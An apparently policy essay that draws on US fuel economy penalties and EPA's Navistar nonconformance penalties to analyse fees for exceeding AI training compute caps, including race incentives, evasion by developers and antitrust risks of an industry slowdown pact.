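Congress created the fuel economy rules in 1975, after an oil crisis. Cars then averaged about 13 miles per gallon. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets a standard for the average fuel economy of each manufacturer's fleet, so a company can sell inefficient models if it sells enough efficient ones. A company that missed the standard owed a fixed amount for each tenth of a mile per gallon it fell short, multiplied by the number of vehicles in its fleet. For many years the amount was $5.50.

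Suppose a company sells 500,000 cars that average two miles per gallon below the standard (invented figures). At $5.50 per tenth of a mile per gallon, it owes $110 per car, or $55 million. If better engines would cost $200 per car, paying is cheaper. At $14 per tenth, it would owe $280 per car, and improving the engines would be cheaper.

The charge was legally a civil penalty, but in practice it worked like an exceedance fee, because a company that paid it could keep selling the same cars. The charge had no upper limit, and the rate for each tenth of a mile per gallon was the same whether a company missed the standard by half a mile per gallon or by ten.

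A company could also cover a shortfall with credits. It earned one credit per vehicle for each tenth of a mile per gallon by which its fleet beat the standard, and it could save the credits or sell them to a competitor. The penalty acted as a price ceiling, so a credit could not sell for more than $5.50. Money from credit sales went to companies that had done better than the law required, while penalties went to the government.

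Some companies paid penalties year after year. Stellantis, which owns Chrysler, paid $190.7 million in 2024 for the 2019 and 2020 model years, according to Reuters' *US tells automakers they face no fuel economy penalties* (2025). Just Auto reports that this came on top of about $400 million for 2016 to 2019, and that General Motors also paid penalties. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Regulatory Tracker* explains that profits on less efficient vehicles were large enough to absorb the penalties. The penalty rate was therefore too low to make every company comply, but it may still have led others to improve their cars or buy credits.

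### A long dispute over the rate

Under President Obama, NHTSA moved to raise the rate to $14. Regulators and manufacturers then argued for years about whether and when the increase should apply. In January 2021 the agency accepted a petition from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a manufacturers' group, and applied the higher rate only from model year 2022. After a change of president, NHTSA's *Civil Penalties* (2022) restored the increase from model year 2019.

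Delaying the start of the higher rate by three model years would save the company in the example $255 million, because it would owe $55 million a year instead of $140 million. That saving is more than the $100 million it would cost to fix the engines for one year, so the company has good reason to spend money on lawyers and lobbying before it spends any on engineering.

Congress ended the dispute in July 2025. Section 40006 of that year's tax and budget act cut the maximum penalty to $0 but left the standards in place, according to Sidley's *Congress Eliminates Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) Penalties*. NHTSA then wrote to manufacturers that they would owe no fines for any year back to 2022. In *Trump regulators to zero out fuel economy fines dating to 2022*, Schwab (2025) quotes a critic who says manufacturers lobbied hard for the change and escaped hundreds of millions of dollars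 in fines.

Slow billing probably made the cancellation larger. Stellantis did not pay its model year 2020 penalties until 2024, so companies could still have owed several years of penalties when Congress acted in 2025. If NHTSA had collected each year's penalties soon after the year ended, Congress would have had to refund them for the same effect, which is harder to defend than waiving penalties that have not been billed.

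Cutting the penalty was also much quicker than loosening the standards. Congress reduced the penalty to zero with a single amendment in a large budget bill. To weaken the standards, NHTSA had to publish a proposal in December 2025, consider comments and issue a final rule, which it now has to defend in court. The rule took effect on 30 November 2026, almost 17 months after the penalty disappeared. If a legislature put an exceedance fee for compute into law, a later majority could likewise cut the fee to a dollar while keeping the cap and claiming that nothing had changed.

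### What happened to credits

Without a penalty, a company that misses the standard has no financial reason to buy credits. Suppose another company in the example spent $100 million to beat the standard by two miles per gallon on 500,000 cars. It earned ten million credits and expected to sell them to companies facing a $14 penalty for $12 each, or $120 million in total. Once the penalty is zero, those credits are worth almost nothing, and a competitor that ignored the standard owes nothing.

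According to National Law Review's *A New Road Ahead*, NHTSA expects the value of existing credits to fall significantly, partly for this reason and partly because it expects manufacturers to meet the weaker standards without them. The new rule requires an average of about 34.9 miles per gallon in model year 2031, down from 49.3 under the earlier standards. It also lowers the standards for model years 2022 to 2026, which reduces manufacturers' past shortfalls and so further reduces demand for credits.

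The rule also ends trading between manufacturers, as NHTSA's *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2025) had proposed. Companies may no longer sell credits earned from model year 2028 onwards. According to AutoSpies' *It's Official* (2026), the government published a correction on the day the rule took effect to make this clear. Credits from model year 2027 and earlier remain usable for up to five years after the year a company earned them. NHTSA allowed this transition because companies had relied on the credit market when they invested in fuel-saving technology. The transition protects their right to sell the credits but not the price they receive.

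Electric car makers have the most to lose. The Los Angeles Times' *California leads lawsuit challenging Trump’s rollback of fuel economy rules* (2026) names Tesla, Rivian and Lucid as companies that earned considerable revenue from selling credits. They lost a second source of federal credits in 2026, when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) repealed its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles along with the credit provisions, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *GHG Mitigation under the Clean Air Act*.

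California and a coalition of states, counties and cities are suing over the new standards, and environmental groups have also sued. They argue that Congress told NHTSA to set standards at the maximum feasible level, and California's attorney general says the new ones require less than the country's vehicles achieved in 2021. Even if they win, stricter standards may change little for now, because there is no fine for breaking them. National Law Review notes that the end of credit trading could matter more later, if a future government restores the penalties or tightens the standards without bringing trading back.

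Developers that used less compute would face the same risk. A developer might spend heavily on more efficient training so that it can sell 20 of its permits. If the government then cut the price ceiling from $10 million to $1 million, those permits would lose 90 percent of their value, even if the number of permits stayed the same. Developers who expect such a cut will invest less in efficiency. The government could reduce the risk by signing contracts to buy back unused permits at a minimum price, since breaking a contract is usually harder than changing a rate.

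### Nonconformance penalties for truck engines

A manufacturer needs a certificate from EPA before it can sell a new heavy truck engine. Since 1977 the Clean Air Act has allowed EPA to certify an engine that fails an emission standard if the manufacturer pays a nonconformance penalty. The payment makes the engine legal to sell, so it works as a fee rather than a fine.

EPA's *Nonconformance Penalties for On-Highway Heavy-Duty Diesel Engines* (2012) explains why Congress wanted manufacturers to have the option of paying a penalty. EPA was to set standards that required technology nobody had yet perfected, and Congress worried that manufacturers that fell behind would have to leave the market. Under the Act, the penalty must depend on how far the engine exceeds the standard, increase periodically, and remove any competitive disadvantage to manufacturers that comply.

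The Act also requires an upper limit on emissions, beyond which EPA accepts no payment. Under the original 1985 regulations, this limit was the previous standard, so a company could delay an improvement but could not make its engines dirtier. The limit applies to each engine and does not restrict how many a manufacturer sells. A manufacturer that sells 10,000 engines at the upper limit adds twice as much pollution as one that sells 5,000. Similarly, a compute cap on single training runs does not limit the number of runs.

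Under its 1985 regulations, EPA can offer the penalty only if it finds that a standard has become harder to meet, that meeting it will take substantial work, and that some manufacturer is likely to fall behind for technological reasons.

### How EPA calculates the amount

The formula tries to charge a manufacturer roughly what it saves by not complying. eCFR's *Calculation and payment of penalty*, the official text of the regulation, uses two rates. For an engine slightly above the standard, the penalty in the first year is:

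Penalty = F × M × (E − S)

E is the engine's emissions and S is the standard. M is the average cost of removing one more gram of pollution, and F is a factor between 1.1 and 1.3 that raises the charge above that average. For most manufacturers, removing the last gram therefore costs less than paying the charge on it.

This rate applies until the penalty reaches A, the average total cost of bringing an engine down from the upper limit to the standard. If X is the emission level at which that happens and L is the upper limit, the penalty above X is:

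Penalty = A + (W − A) × (E − X) / (L − X)

W is the total cost for an engine that is more expensive to fix than 90 percent of engines. A manufacturer at the upper limit therefore pays W, which is more than compliance would cost most of its competitors.

A 1991 EPA standard limited the lightest class of heavy diesel engines to 5.0 grams of nitrogen oxides per horsepower-hour of work. For this standard, EPA set M at $1,167, F at 1.2, A at $830 and W at $946, according to FindLaw, a legal reference site. With the earlier standard of 6.0 grams as the upper limit, X is about 5.59 grams.

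| Emissions (grams per horsepower-hour) | Penalty per engine in the first year |
|---|---|
| 5.0 | None |
| 5.3 | $420 |
| 5.5 | $700 |
| 5.8 | $889 |
| 6.0 | $946 |
| Above 6.0 | EPA refuses the certificate |

The first grams above the standard cost about $1,400 each, but beyond 5.59 the rate drops to about $285 per gram. For snapper fishers, by contrast, the rate rises with the excess. EPA's rate falls because the agency bases it on what manufacturers save, without counting the pollution's harm to other people. EPA relies on the upper limit to prevent large excesses.

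EPA multiplies the penalty by an adjustment factor each year. If no manufacturer used the option in the previous year, the penalty rises only with inflation. If any did, it rises faster, and the increase is larger when more engines used the option. A manufacturer may keep paying for as many years as it likes, but the penalty keeps rising. A compute fee could have a similar rule, so that heavy use in one year automatically raised the price for the next.

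A manufacturer that later replaces the engine with one that complies can get part of its money back. The refund covers a share of the engineering cost included in the penalty and shrinks each year, reaching zero in the eighth year. In the 1991 example, a manufacturer at the upper limit that complied in the second year would recover only about $90 of the $946 it had paid on each engine. If it complied in the fifth year, it would recover about half as much.

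EPA bases the amount manufacturers pay on tests of engines from the production line. Manufacturers normally pay within 30 days of the end of each quarter, which leaves far less unpaid money for a later Congress to forgive than the fuel economy penalties did.

### Navistar runs out of credits

In 2001 EPA ordered a 95 percent cut in nitrogen oxides from heavy truck engines by 2010, to 0.20 grams per horsepower-hour. Most manufacturers spent hundreds of millions of dollars on selective catalytic reduction, which uses a fluid and a catalyst in the exhaust system to turn nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. Navistar, an American truck maker, tried to meet the standard by recirculating exhaust gas through the engine instead.

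Navistar's method didn't work well enough. DieselNet's *US EPA adopts final NCP rule, allows Navistar to sell non-compliant engines* (2012) puts the engines' emissions at about 0.40 to 0.50 grams. Navistar could still sell them because it had saved emission credits, which manufacturers earn by making engines cleaner than the rules require. Those earlier reductions offset the new excess, like a make-good rule that a company satisfies in advance. Nonconformance penalties require no such offset, so pollution covered by a payment adds to the total.

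In October 2011 Navistar told EPA that its credits would run out during 2012. EPA thought they might last only three or four months. Navistar said that without the option to pay, it would have to stop making its largest trucks and engines for the US market, according to Heavy Duty Trucking.

On 31 January 2012, EPA issued an interim rule that let manufacturers sell engines emitting up to 0.50 grams, two and a half times the standard, if they paid a nonconformance penalty of up to $1,919 per engine. Any manufacturer could pay, but only Navistar needed to. DieselNet reports that Navistar recorded a $10 million charge for the penalties in the second quarter of 2012. That equals the maximum penalty on about 5,200 of its largest engines.

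### Two rulings on procedure

Mack, Volvo, Daimler, Detroit Diesel and Cummins challenged the interim rule, complaining that the penalty was far below the cost of the catalytic system and that EPA had skipped the usual public comment period. After the ruling, a Volvo spokesman said the company wanted a level playing field, according to Equipment World's *Court rejects EPA's Navistar engine exemption*.

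In June 2012, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck the rule down in *Mack Trucks, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency*. An agency may skip public comment in an emergency, but the judges saw no emergency beyond Navistar's finances. They agreed with the competitors that the rule's only purpose was "to rescue a lone manufacturer from the folly of its own choices." EPA had pointed to harm to Navistar's workers, customers and suppliers, but the court answered that any manufacturer whose product fails a standard could make the same claim.

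The court also commented on the final rule that EPA was preparing. The judges described these penalties as a temporary bridge for companies that had made every effort to comply, and thought they were probably inappropriate for a company that had chosen not to use a working technology. They were also highly skeptical that a $1,919 penalty protected the companies that had complied.

EPA issued the final rule in September 2012 and nearly doubled the maximum penalty, to $3,775 per engine. The penalty for an engine at 0.30 grams was $1,259, and it rose by about $1,258 with each further tenth of a gram. EPA expected the maximum to pass $5,000 by 2015, an increase of about 10 percent a year. EPA had tried to skip the public comment period, but it said the penalty had doubled mainly because of what it learned then about the prices of fuel and of the exhaust fluid that the catalytic system uses. At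 the final price, 5,200 engines at the upper limit would have cost Navistar almost $20 million instead of $10 million.

Competitors challenged this rule too, and the D.C. Circuit struck it down in *Daimler Trucks North America LLC v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2013). The regulations had allowed penalties only if substantial work "will be required" to meet a standard. By 2012 the standard had been fully in force for two years and most manufacturers already met it. EPA changed the wording so that it could count work companies had already done, but it never told the public it was considering the change.

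Neither decision settled whether the penalty was high enough. By the second, the question no longer mattered much to Navistar, which had announced in July 2012 that it would switch to the catalytic system (FleetOwner, *EPA loses final legal battle over Navistar's EGR engines*). EPA's lawyer told the court that all of Navistar's engines would comply by the start of 2014.

The competitors could sue partly because the Clean Air Act protects manufacturers that comply, which the court cited when it allowed their first case to proceed. A similar clause in a compute law would let developers that stayed under the cap challenge a fee that was too low. It would also let them delay a safety valve that the regulator needed quickly.

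### Whether a payment can be fair to companies that complied

EPA tried to make the payment match the cost of compliance, but even if its estimate is accurate, a manufacturer that pays keeps some advantage over one that complies. Suppose, using invented figures, that a competitor spent $300 million developing its catalytic system and expects to sell 300,000 engines. Its development cost is $1,000 per engine, but this rises to $2,000 if it sells only 150,000. A company that pays the penalty avoids this risk because it owes money only for the engines it sells.

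Timing made this worse in Navistar's case. EPA had always proposed such penalties before a new standard took effect, so manufacturers could compare the penalty with the cost of complying. This time it offered the penalty after Navistar's competitors had already paid for the technology. A regulator that wants to let developers pay to exceed a compute cap should announce this, with the price or the formula, before they decide how to comply. If it adds the option later because a large developer is in trouble, developers that planned around the cap will have a good case that they spent money to comply with a rule their competitor was allowed to avoid.

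The regulator also needs cost estimates from companies that have a stake in the result. Competitors gave EPA some cost information before the interim rule, and most of the later comments on the penalty's level argued that it should be higher. Navistar stood to gain from a low estimate. EPA could at least check these claims against market prices for engine equipment and fluid, but a compute regulator would have no such prices.

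### Keeping a strict standard when one company fails

EPA defends these penalties by arguing that without them it might have to set weaker standards for everyone. If one large manufacturer could not comply in time, EPA would have to either let it shut down production or relax the rule for the whole industry. With the penalty, EPA can set a standard that most companies will meet and charge any that don't.

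The Navistar case supports this up to a point. The standard stayed at 0.20 grams throughout, every other manufacturer had to meet it, and the exception was brief. EPA expected few engine types to use the penalty and judged the environmental effect small. It is less clear that the price persuaded Navistar to change. The company announced its switch a month after the court struck down the $1,919 penalty and before EPA set the higher one, so it may have been more worried about losing the option to pay than about the price.

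The option to pay may also have encouraged Navistar to take the risk. A manufacturer that expects EPA to let it pay a penalty has less reason to abandon a doubtful technology early. The court's comments would reduce that expectation, since they suggest that a company cannot count on being allowed to pay when its competitors have shown that the standard is achievable.

For about half a century, manufacturers could pay a penalty if they missed US fuel economy standards. The government still removed the penalty and then weakened the standards. An option to pay can help a company that struggles to comply, but it does much less to protect a standard from a government that objects to it.

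The case for letting companies pay when they cannot meet a standard for technical reasons is also weaker for compute than it was for engines. Navistar could not make its engines meet the standard in time, and without a certificate it could not have sold any of them. A developer at a compute cap can always comply by using less compute, and it keeps the models it has already trained, so the regulator can refuse to sell it the right to exceed the cap without closing it down. The engine rules would be a closer precedent if a developer's cap were cut suddenly and it could no longer fulfil contracts it had already signed with customers. A temporary payment option with a firm upper limit could then give it time to adjust, provided the regulator could be sure that the extra compute went to those customers and not to a new model.

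## How competing AI developers would respond to a fee

When EPA let Navistar pay for engines that missed a standard, it tried to charge roughly what complying would have cost. That method doesn't work well for AI, because a developer that pays to exceed a compute cap may also win customers from its rivals with a better model. Its lead over those rivals can be worth far more than the compute.

### A fee of $2 billion

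An Nvidia H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. At 40 percent of that speed, a training run of 10^27 FLOP takes about 690 million H100-hours. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the rental price of an H100 at $2.95 an hour on 28 November, so the run would cost about $2.0 billion.

That price is uncertain. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that providers' median advertised price was $3.53 in mid-October. The run would have cost $1.9 billion at the $2.74 transaction price and $2.4 billion at the advertised price. It could cost $2.9 billion on newer B200 chips, which rented for $9.52 an hour in November, or about $4.19 per H100-equivalent.

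Suppose a developer could make this run lawful by paying a fee equal to the run's rental cost, $2.0 billion. Anthropic's prospectus shows how such a fee would compare with a large developer's finances. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* gives the company's 2025 revenue, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* gives its compute costs, and The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) gives its latest revenue and cash. For OpenAI, The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* repeats a figure that one unnamed source gave Reuters.

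| Measure | Amount | Fee as a share | Audit status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, revenue in 2025 | $4.59 billion | 44% | Probably audited |
| Anthropic, revenue in the third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | 12% | Probably unaudited |
| Anthropic, revenue in the first nine months of 2026 | $33.24 billion | 6% | Probably unaudited |
| Anthropic, compute and infrastructure costs in the first half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | 23% | Probably unaudited |
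| Anthropic, cash and short-term investments on 30 September 2026 | $131.8 billion | 1.5% | Probably unaudited |
| OpenAI, annualized revenue in October 2026 | $50 billion | 4% | Unaudited |

US rules require the annual accounts in a prospectus to be audited, but not the interim accounts. The OpenAI figure is the least reliable because it comes from one person's account of what the company told investors. The same person said OpenAI projected $70 billion by the end of 2026, which would lower the fee's share to about 3 percent.

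A fee equal to nearly half of Anthropic's 2025 revenue would be only about 11 days of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. But revenue overstates what the company can afford. It had an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, which the fee would have increased to about $2.6 billion. It has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, with $69.8 billion due within a year. It could still pay the fee from its cash, and its November share sale raised another $81.3 billion.

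Large developers can also borrow. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt raised for computing facilities that Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. But those lenders can seize chips or buildings if the payments stop, and Broadcom and Google back much of the debt. A loan to pay a fee would not buy anything that lenders could seize. Investors wanted 8.5 percent interest on the part of the chip loan that ranked last for repayment and had no backing from either company. At that rate, interest on $2.0 billion would be about $170 million a year.

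For a startup, the same fee could be prohibitive. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* describes Instinct, a fast-growing company that recently raised $1 billion at a valuation of $10 billion. The fee would be twice what Instinct raised, not counting the cost of renting chips.

### A race between two companies

Whether a developer pays depends on what it gains by exceeding the cap. Suppose two companies each decide whether to exceed it. The table uses invented payoffs, in arbitrary units of money, with company A's result first.

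| What the companies do | No fee | Fee of 6 | Fee of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither exceeds the cap | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Only A exceeds it | 10, −8 | 4, −8 | −4, −8 |
| Both exceed it | 2, 2 | −4, −4 | −12, −12 |

Without a fee, developer A gains 10 by exceeding the cap, whatever developer B does. A gets 10 instead of 0 if B stays under the cap, and 2 instead of −8 if B exceeds it. B faces the same choice, so both exceed the cap.

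A fee of 6 reduces the gain from exceeding the cap to 4, so both companies still exceed it. The government collects 12, and each company ends at −4. Both would be better off if both stayed under the cap, but neither can bring that about alone.

Suppose each company that exceeds the cap also does 6 units of harm to the public. It lowers its rival's payoff by 8, from 0 to −8 if the rival stays under the cap and from 10 to 2 if it doesn't. The total harm to others is 14, so the usual advice to charge 6, for the public harm alone, would set the fee too low. A fee of 14 would deter both companies, as would any fee above 10.

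When a company exceeds the cap, 8 of the 10 it gains comes from its rival, so the two companies together gain only 2 while the public loses 6. One could still object that governments don't charge businesses for taking customers from one another. That objection is stronger if customers benefit. If each larger model were worth 5 to its users beyond what they paid, the right fee would be 9. Both companies would pay it, and society would gain 1 from each model.

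The government also has to be careful about returning the fees to the companies. If it divided the proceeds equally between the two, each would get back half of its own payment. A fee of 14 would then cost a company only 7, and both would exceed the cap again.

### Fear of falling behind

Real companies don't know these payoffs. Suppose the cost of falling behind is 20 instead of 8, perhaps because customers move to the leader and stay there. If B stays under the cap, exceeding it is still worth 10 to A. If B exceeds the cap, doing the same is worth 22 to A, because A gets 2 instead of −20. With a fee of 14, A should stay under the cap if it expects B to do so, but should pay the fee if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that B will exceed the cap. The fee must be above 22 to deter A regardless of what it expects B to do.

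A fee that looks high enough on average can still fail to keep developers under the cap if two companies distrust each other. The regulator could reassure them by publishing every application to exceed the cap before the run begins, though this would reveal part of a developer's plans to its competitors.

A company may also discover a new method that the regulator doesn't know about. If the method raises the value of exceeding the cap from 10 to 16, the company will pay the fee of 14. This is a good result if the extra 6 comes from making something more useful and a bad one if it comes from taking more business from the rival, but the regulator can't tell which from the payment.

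Now suppose B is abroad and pays no fee. B exceeds the cap, so under the original payoffs A gets −8 if it stays under the cap and 2 minus the fee if it doesn't. A fee of 14 still deters A, but B gains 10 and its model still causes harm of 6 to the public. The fee halves the total harm and leaves A 10 worse off than it would be without the fee.

The home government could charge B for selling in its market, but if only 4 of B's gain comes from customers there, B will leave the market rather than pay more than 4. The government could also limit B's access to chips. EconoTimes reports that US restrictions could delay Chinese developer Z.ai's next model from November 2026 until 2027. Calero thinks the United States could slow down alone if its lead over China became wide enough, and would otherwise need an international agreement.

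### Who would buy the excess

Few companies could afford a $2.0 billion fee, and those few already have a large share of the world's compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Anthropic at least a million, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Together, OpenAI and Anthropic had 15 to 20 percent of the AI compute in operation. In one of Epoch's illustrations, two companies that start with a fifth of the total and grow a third faster than the world as a whole have about 80 percent within five years.

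How a valve affects smaller developers depends on its design. Under a price ceiling, a rich developer can't outbid a poor one for permits, because the regulator sells to everyone at the same price. With a limited reserve of permits, one buyer can take them all. Even if permits were unlimited, the developers who bought them would compete for the existing chips. The Hindustan Times article on the compute shortage reports that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract has risen 60 percent in a year, and that providers often want up to 30 percent of the price of a multiyear contract in advance.

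A price also does not keep out the most dangerous buyers. Calero generally likes taxes because they let the most valuable activities continue, but he makes an exception where the companies willing to pay most also pose the most risk. He expects this if the main worry is AI that speeds up its own development. Suppose one developer values each extra unit of compute at $8 million for a customer service product. Another values it at $15 million because it uses AI to improve its next AI, and each improvement makes the next one come faster. A fee of $10 million per unit would deter the first developer but not the second.

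The case for a price is that officials may otherwise allocate scarce compute badly. Google's trouble allocating its own compute gives this some support. According to Hindustan Times, co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes overrides the formal process for dividing compute between projects, and the company's researchers disagree fiercely over who should get it. A regulator allocating a whole country's compute would face stronger pressure from people who know far more than it does.

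Permit trading could also help small developers. Some startups have resold computing capacity after demand for their products fell short, and a small developer could similarly sell spare permits. But trading could widen the gap between developers, even when both sides benefit. In the largest recent resale of computing capacity, xAI agreed in 2026 to rent Anthropic its Colossus 1 data center, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of another, for up to $15 billion a year. Both companies presumably gained. On end-of-2025 figures, however, moving Colossus 1 alone would raise Anthropic's compute from about one and a half times xAI's to almost four times, although xAI is also building more.

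The argument for a price is therefore good for compute that serves customers but weaker for compute that leading companies use for research. If a regulator could tell the two uses apart, it could sell unlimited extra permits for serving customers and limit how much extra research compute each developer may buy.

### Rushing and hoarding

Suppose the fee for a run of 10^27 FLOP is due to rise from $2.0 billion to $3.0 billion on 1 January. A developer that finishes in December saves $1 billion, so it would be willing to pay up to $1.45 more for each of the run's 690 million chip-hours. Doubling the number of H100s from 300,000 to 600,000 would shorten the run from about 96 days to 48. The developer would have good reason to rent the extra chips, and to skip tests that might interrupt the run.

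The regulator could instead raise the fee every month. A rise of 50 percent a year is about 3.4 percent a month, so finishing a month early would save $69 million rather than $1 billion. This would remove the rush before a deadline, but developers would still gain by training sooner. Raising the fee without notice would remove that advantage too, but developers would no longer know what exceeding the cap would cost, and giving them that certainty is one of the main reasons to have a valve.

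If developers can save permits, they will buy them before the price rises and hold them, as companies did in carbon markets. In a race, they also have reason to hoard permits to keep rivals from using them. In the example, keeping B under the cap is worth 8 to A, whether or not A exceeds it. If the regulator had only two permits for excess use, A would pay up to 10 for the one it wanted to use and up to 8 for the other to keep it from B.

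Permits that expire at the end of the year and a limit on each company's purchases would both make stockpiling harder. But a developer with expiring permits may start a low-value run in December to avoid wasting them. A strict purchase limit also hurts companies that are only being careful. Some already contract for more computing capacity than they need because they can't predict what will be available later. The regulator couldn't tell from a company's unused permits whether it was only being careful.

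### Splitting up and relabelling research

A developer could split into several companies to avoid the higher rates of a rising fee. Calero would have the regulator count related companies as one, but ownership in the industry makes it hard to decide which companies are related. At the price of Anthropic's share sale, Amazon and Google each held a stake worth more than $100 billion, or at least 6 percent of the company. If the law grouped companies linked by a stake of 5 percent or more, it would count Amazon, Google and Anthropic as one developer, even though Google competes with Anthropic in AI.

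The regulator could instead ask who controls each company. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes through a single share, so Google and Amazon would count separately from Anthropic. But a developer could evade this test by financing a research company, leaving its founders in control and buying whatever they discovered. A test of ownership would catch this arrangement, but also many ordinary investments.

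A developer can also avoid the fee without moving its research by reporting it as customer service, just as fishers could avoid deemed values by reporting a different species. If a developer uses 200 units of compute to serve customers and disguises research equal to 5 percent of that amount, it hides ten units. At a fee of $10 million per unit, it avoids $100 million. The amount it can hide this way grows with its customer business.

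Auditors could compare reported customer use with sales. Many of Anthropic's customers pay by the token, so billing records show roughly how much work its models did for them. Billing records would be less informative for subscriptions at a fixed monthly price, and free use isn't billed. A developer could also have a friendly company buy tokens and return the output as training data, so that compute that contributed to research would appear on a genuine customer invoice.

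### Better algorithms

A fee on compute makes any method that needs less of it more valuable. If a run costs $2.0 billion in rent and another $2.0 billion in fees, a method that halves the compute saves $2.0 billion, compared with $1.0 billion without the fee. Regulators want companies to find such savings in a carbon market, but more efficient methods undermine a compute cap meant to slow AI down.

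The regulator could lower the cap each year as algorithms improve, but it would first have to measure the improvement. Developers would then have a reason to keep new methods secret, since publishing one would lower the cap for everyone, including its inventor. Secrecy would slow the spread of new methods, which the regulator may want, but it would also leave the regulator with worse evidence of how capable a model trained under the cap could be.

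Calero's limit on research compute would directly slow the search for better algorithms, but some discoveries come from outside the companies. Calero's example is FlashAttention, a method for making models run more efficiently. He thinks restricting what academics and startups may study would cause serious political problems.

### Lobbying for a higher fee

Developers would lobby over the fee's level, what counts as excess and when the rules take effect. For a company that expects to pay a $2.0 billion fee on each run, raising the chance of repeal by 10 percentage points is worth $200 million a run. US carmakers had less at stake when Congress cut their fuel-economy penalty to zero.

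Some developers may want a higher fee. In the race without a fee, both companies exceed the cap and A gets 2. Suppose the government charges 6 and B can't raise the money. A pays, exceeds the cap alone and gets 4, double its profit without the fee, while B falls to −8. A would prefer any fee below 8 to none, as long as B can't afford it. Developers with the most cash may therefore support a fee in public and gain from it, even if they are sincere about its safety benefits.

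An independent body could set the fee by a published formula, which would leave less room for favours. But the body would still need information from the developers, and the legislature could overrule it. The body could also charge small developers less, so that the fee didn't protect the largest ones, but this would give large developers another reason to split up.

### When developers agree on the limit themselves

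In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI companies to slow down together. According to Holland & Knight, he suggested that companies in democratic countries might agree on limits to training compute, among other things, and acknowledged that some forms of coordination would need government support. Companies could in principle add a fee to such a limit, for example by each agreeing to pay $10 million into a common fund for every unit of compute it used above its share.

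A compute cap or fee agreed among competing developers would be legally risky in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge many agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat price fixing and agreements to restrict output as illegal without that weighing, and Holland & Knight's lawyers think a safety argument would be unlikely to save an agreement whose only purpose was to restrict output. A joint compute cap could be treated as an agreement to restrict output, because it limits what competitors can produce. A joint fee might look like price fixing, since it would raise every member's costs by an agreed amount. If the fund then returned the money to its members, they could charge customers more and keep the difference.

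Courts also look at how companies frame their cooperation. Competitors that fund safety research together but each set their own schedules are in a much stronger legal position than competitors that agree to slow down. A federal law on cooperative research gives only part of the protection a pacing agreement would need.

On 18 September 2026, four customers filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). They allege an illegal agreement to slow the improvement of competing products and seek triple damages, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). They have no internal documents and rely almost entirely on public statements. Amodei wrote that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company wouldn't wait for one. The next day,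 OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

The plaintiffs argue that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead, although Congress had passed no exemption and no agency had ordered them to slow down. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. Koenig (2026), in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*, reports that in late October the plaintiffs were still fighting SpaceXAI's attempt to separate itself from the case and move to arbitration.

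A fee set by statute would avoid most of this danger, because developers would be obeying a law instead of keeping an agreement with competitors. They would still have to be careful about discussing with each other how much compute above the cap each planned to pay for.

### The cartel charge

Some critics think pacing would create a cartel even with the government's help. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, published in The American Conservative, argues that regulation would burden newcomers more than established companies, and that a joint slowdown would let the leaders cut their spending without fear that a rival would overtake them. It compares the idea to the 1930s plans of Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, for trade associations to keep prices high. It adds that railway companies lobbied for published rates, which let each see when another was undercutting the cartel. A public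 register of compute use could serve the same purpose, though it would also reassure companies that their rivals were keeping to a cap.

Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so they could coordinate a slowdown. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, called the request "moat-digging." Hanley and Rao (2026) call it a ruse in their Washington Monthly article, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

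Amodei argues that the most effective way to slow down is to regulate every US company at the frontier, including those that would refuse to cooperate. Such a law would at least not depend on a private agreement. His proposal to place outside evaluators inside AI companies doesn't require competitors to agree, and Anthropic committed to it on its own.

Antitrust officials have said that real safety work doesn't need an exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, as saying that the law doesn't prohibit such work. Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, offered to meet any leading AI company with a concern. The department can also review a planned collaboration in advance. In 2014, it and the Federal Trade Commission said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely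 to break the law. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller, an antitrust lawyer, also sees more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

None of this covers an agreement on how fast to develop AI. The 2014 statement dealt with technical warnings, while a compute cap limits what companies produce. Official guidance also doesn't stop customers from suing, and courts may disagree with it. To set a binding cap or fee among themselves, developers would probably need an act of Congress, which could instead set the cap itself.

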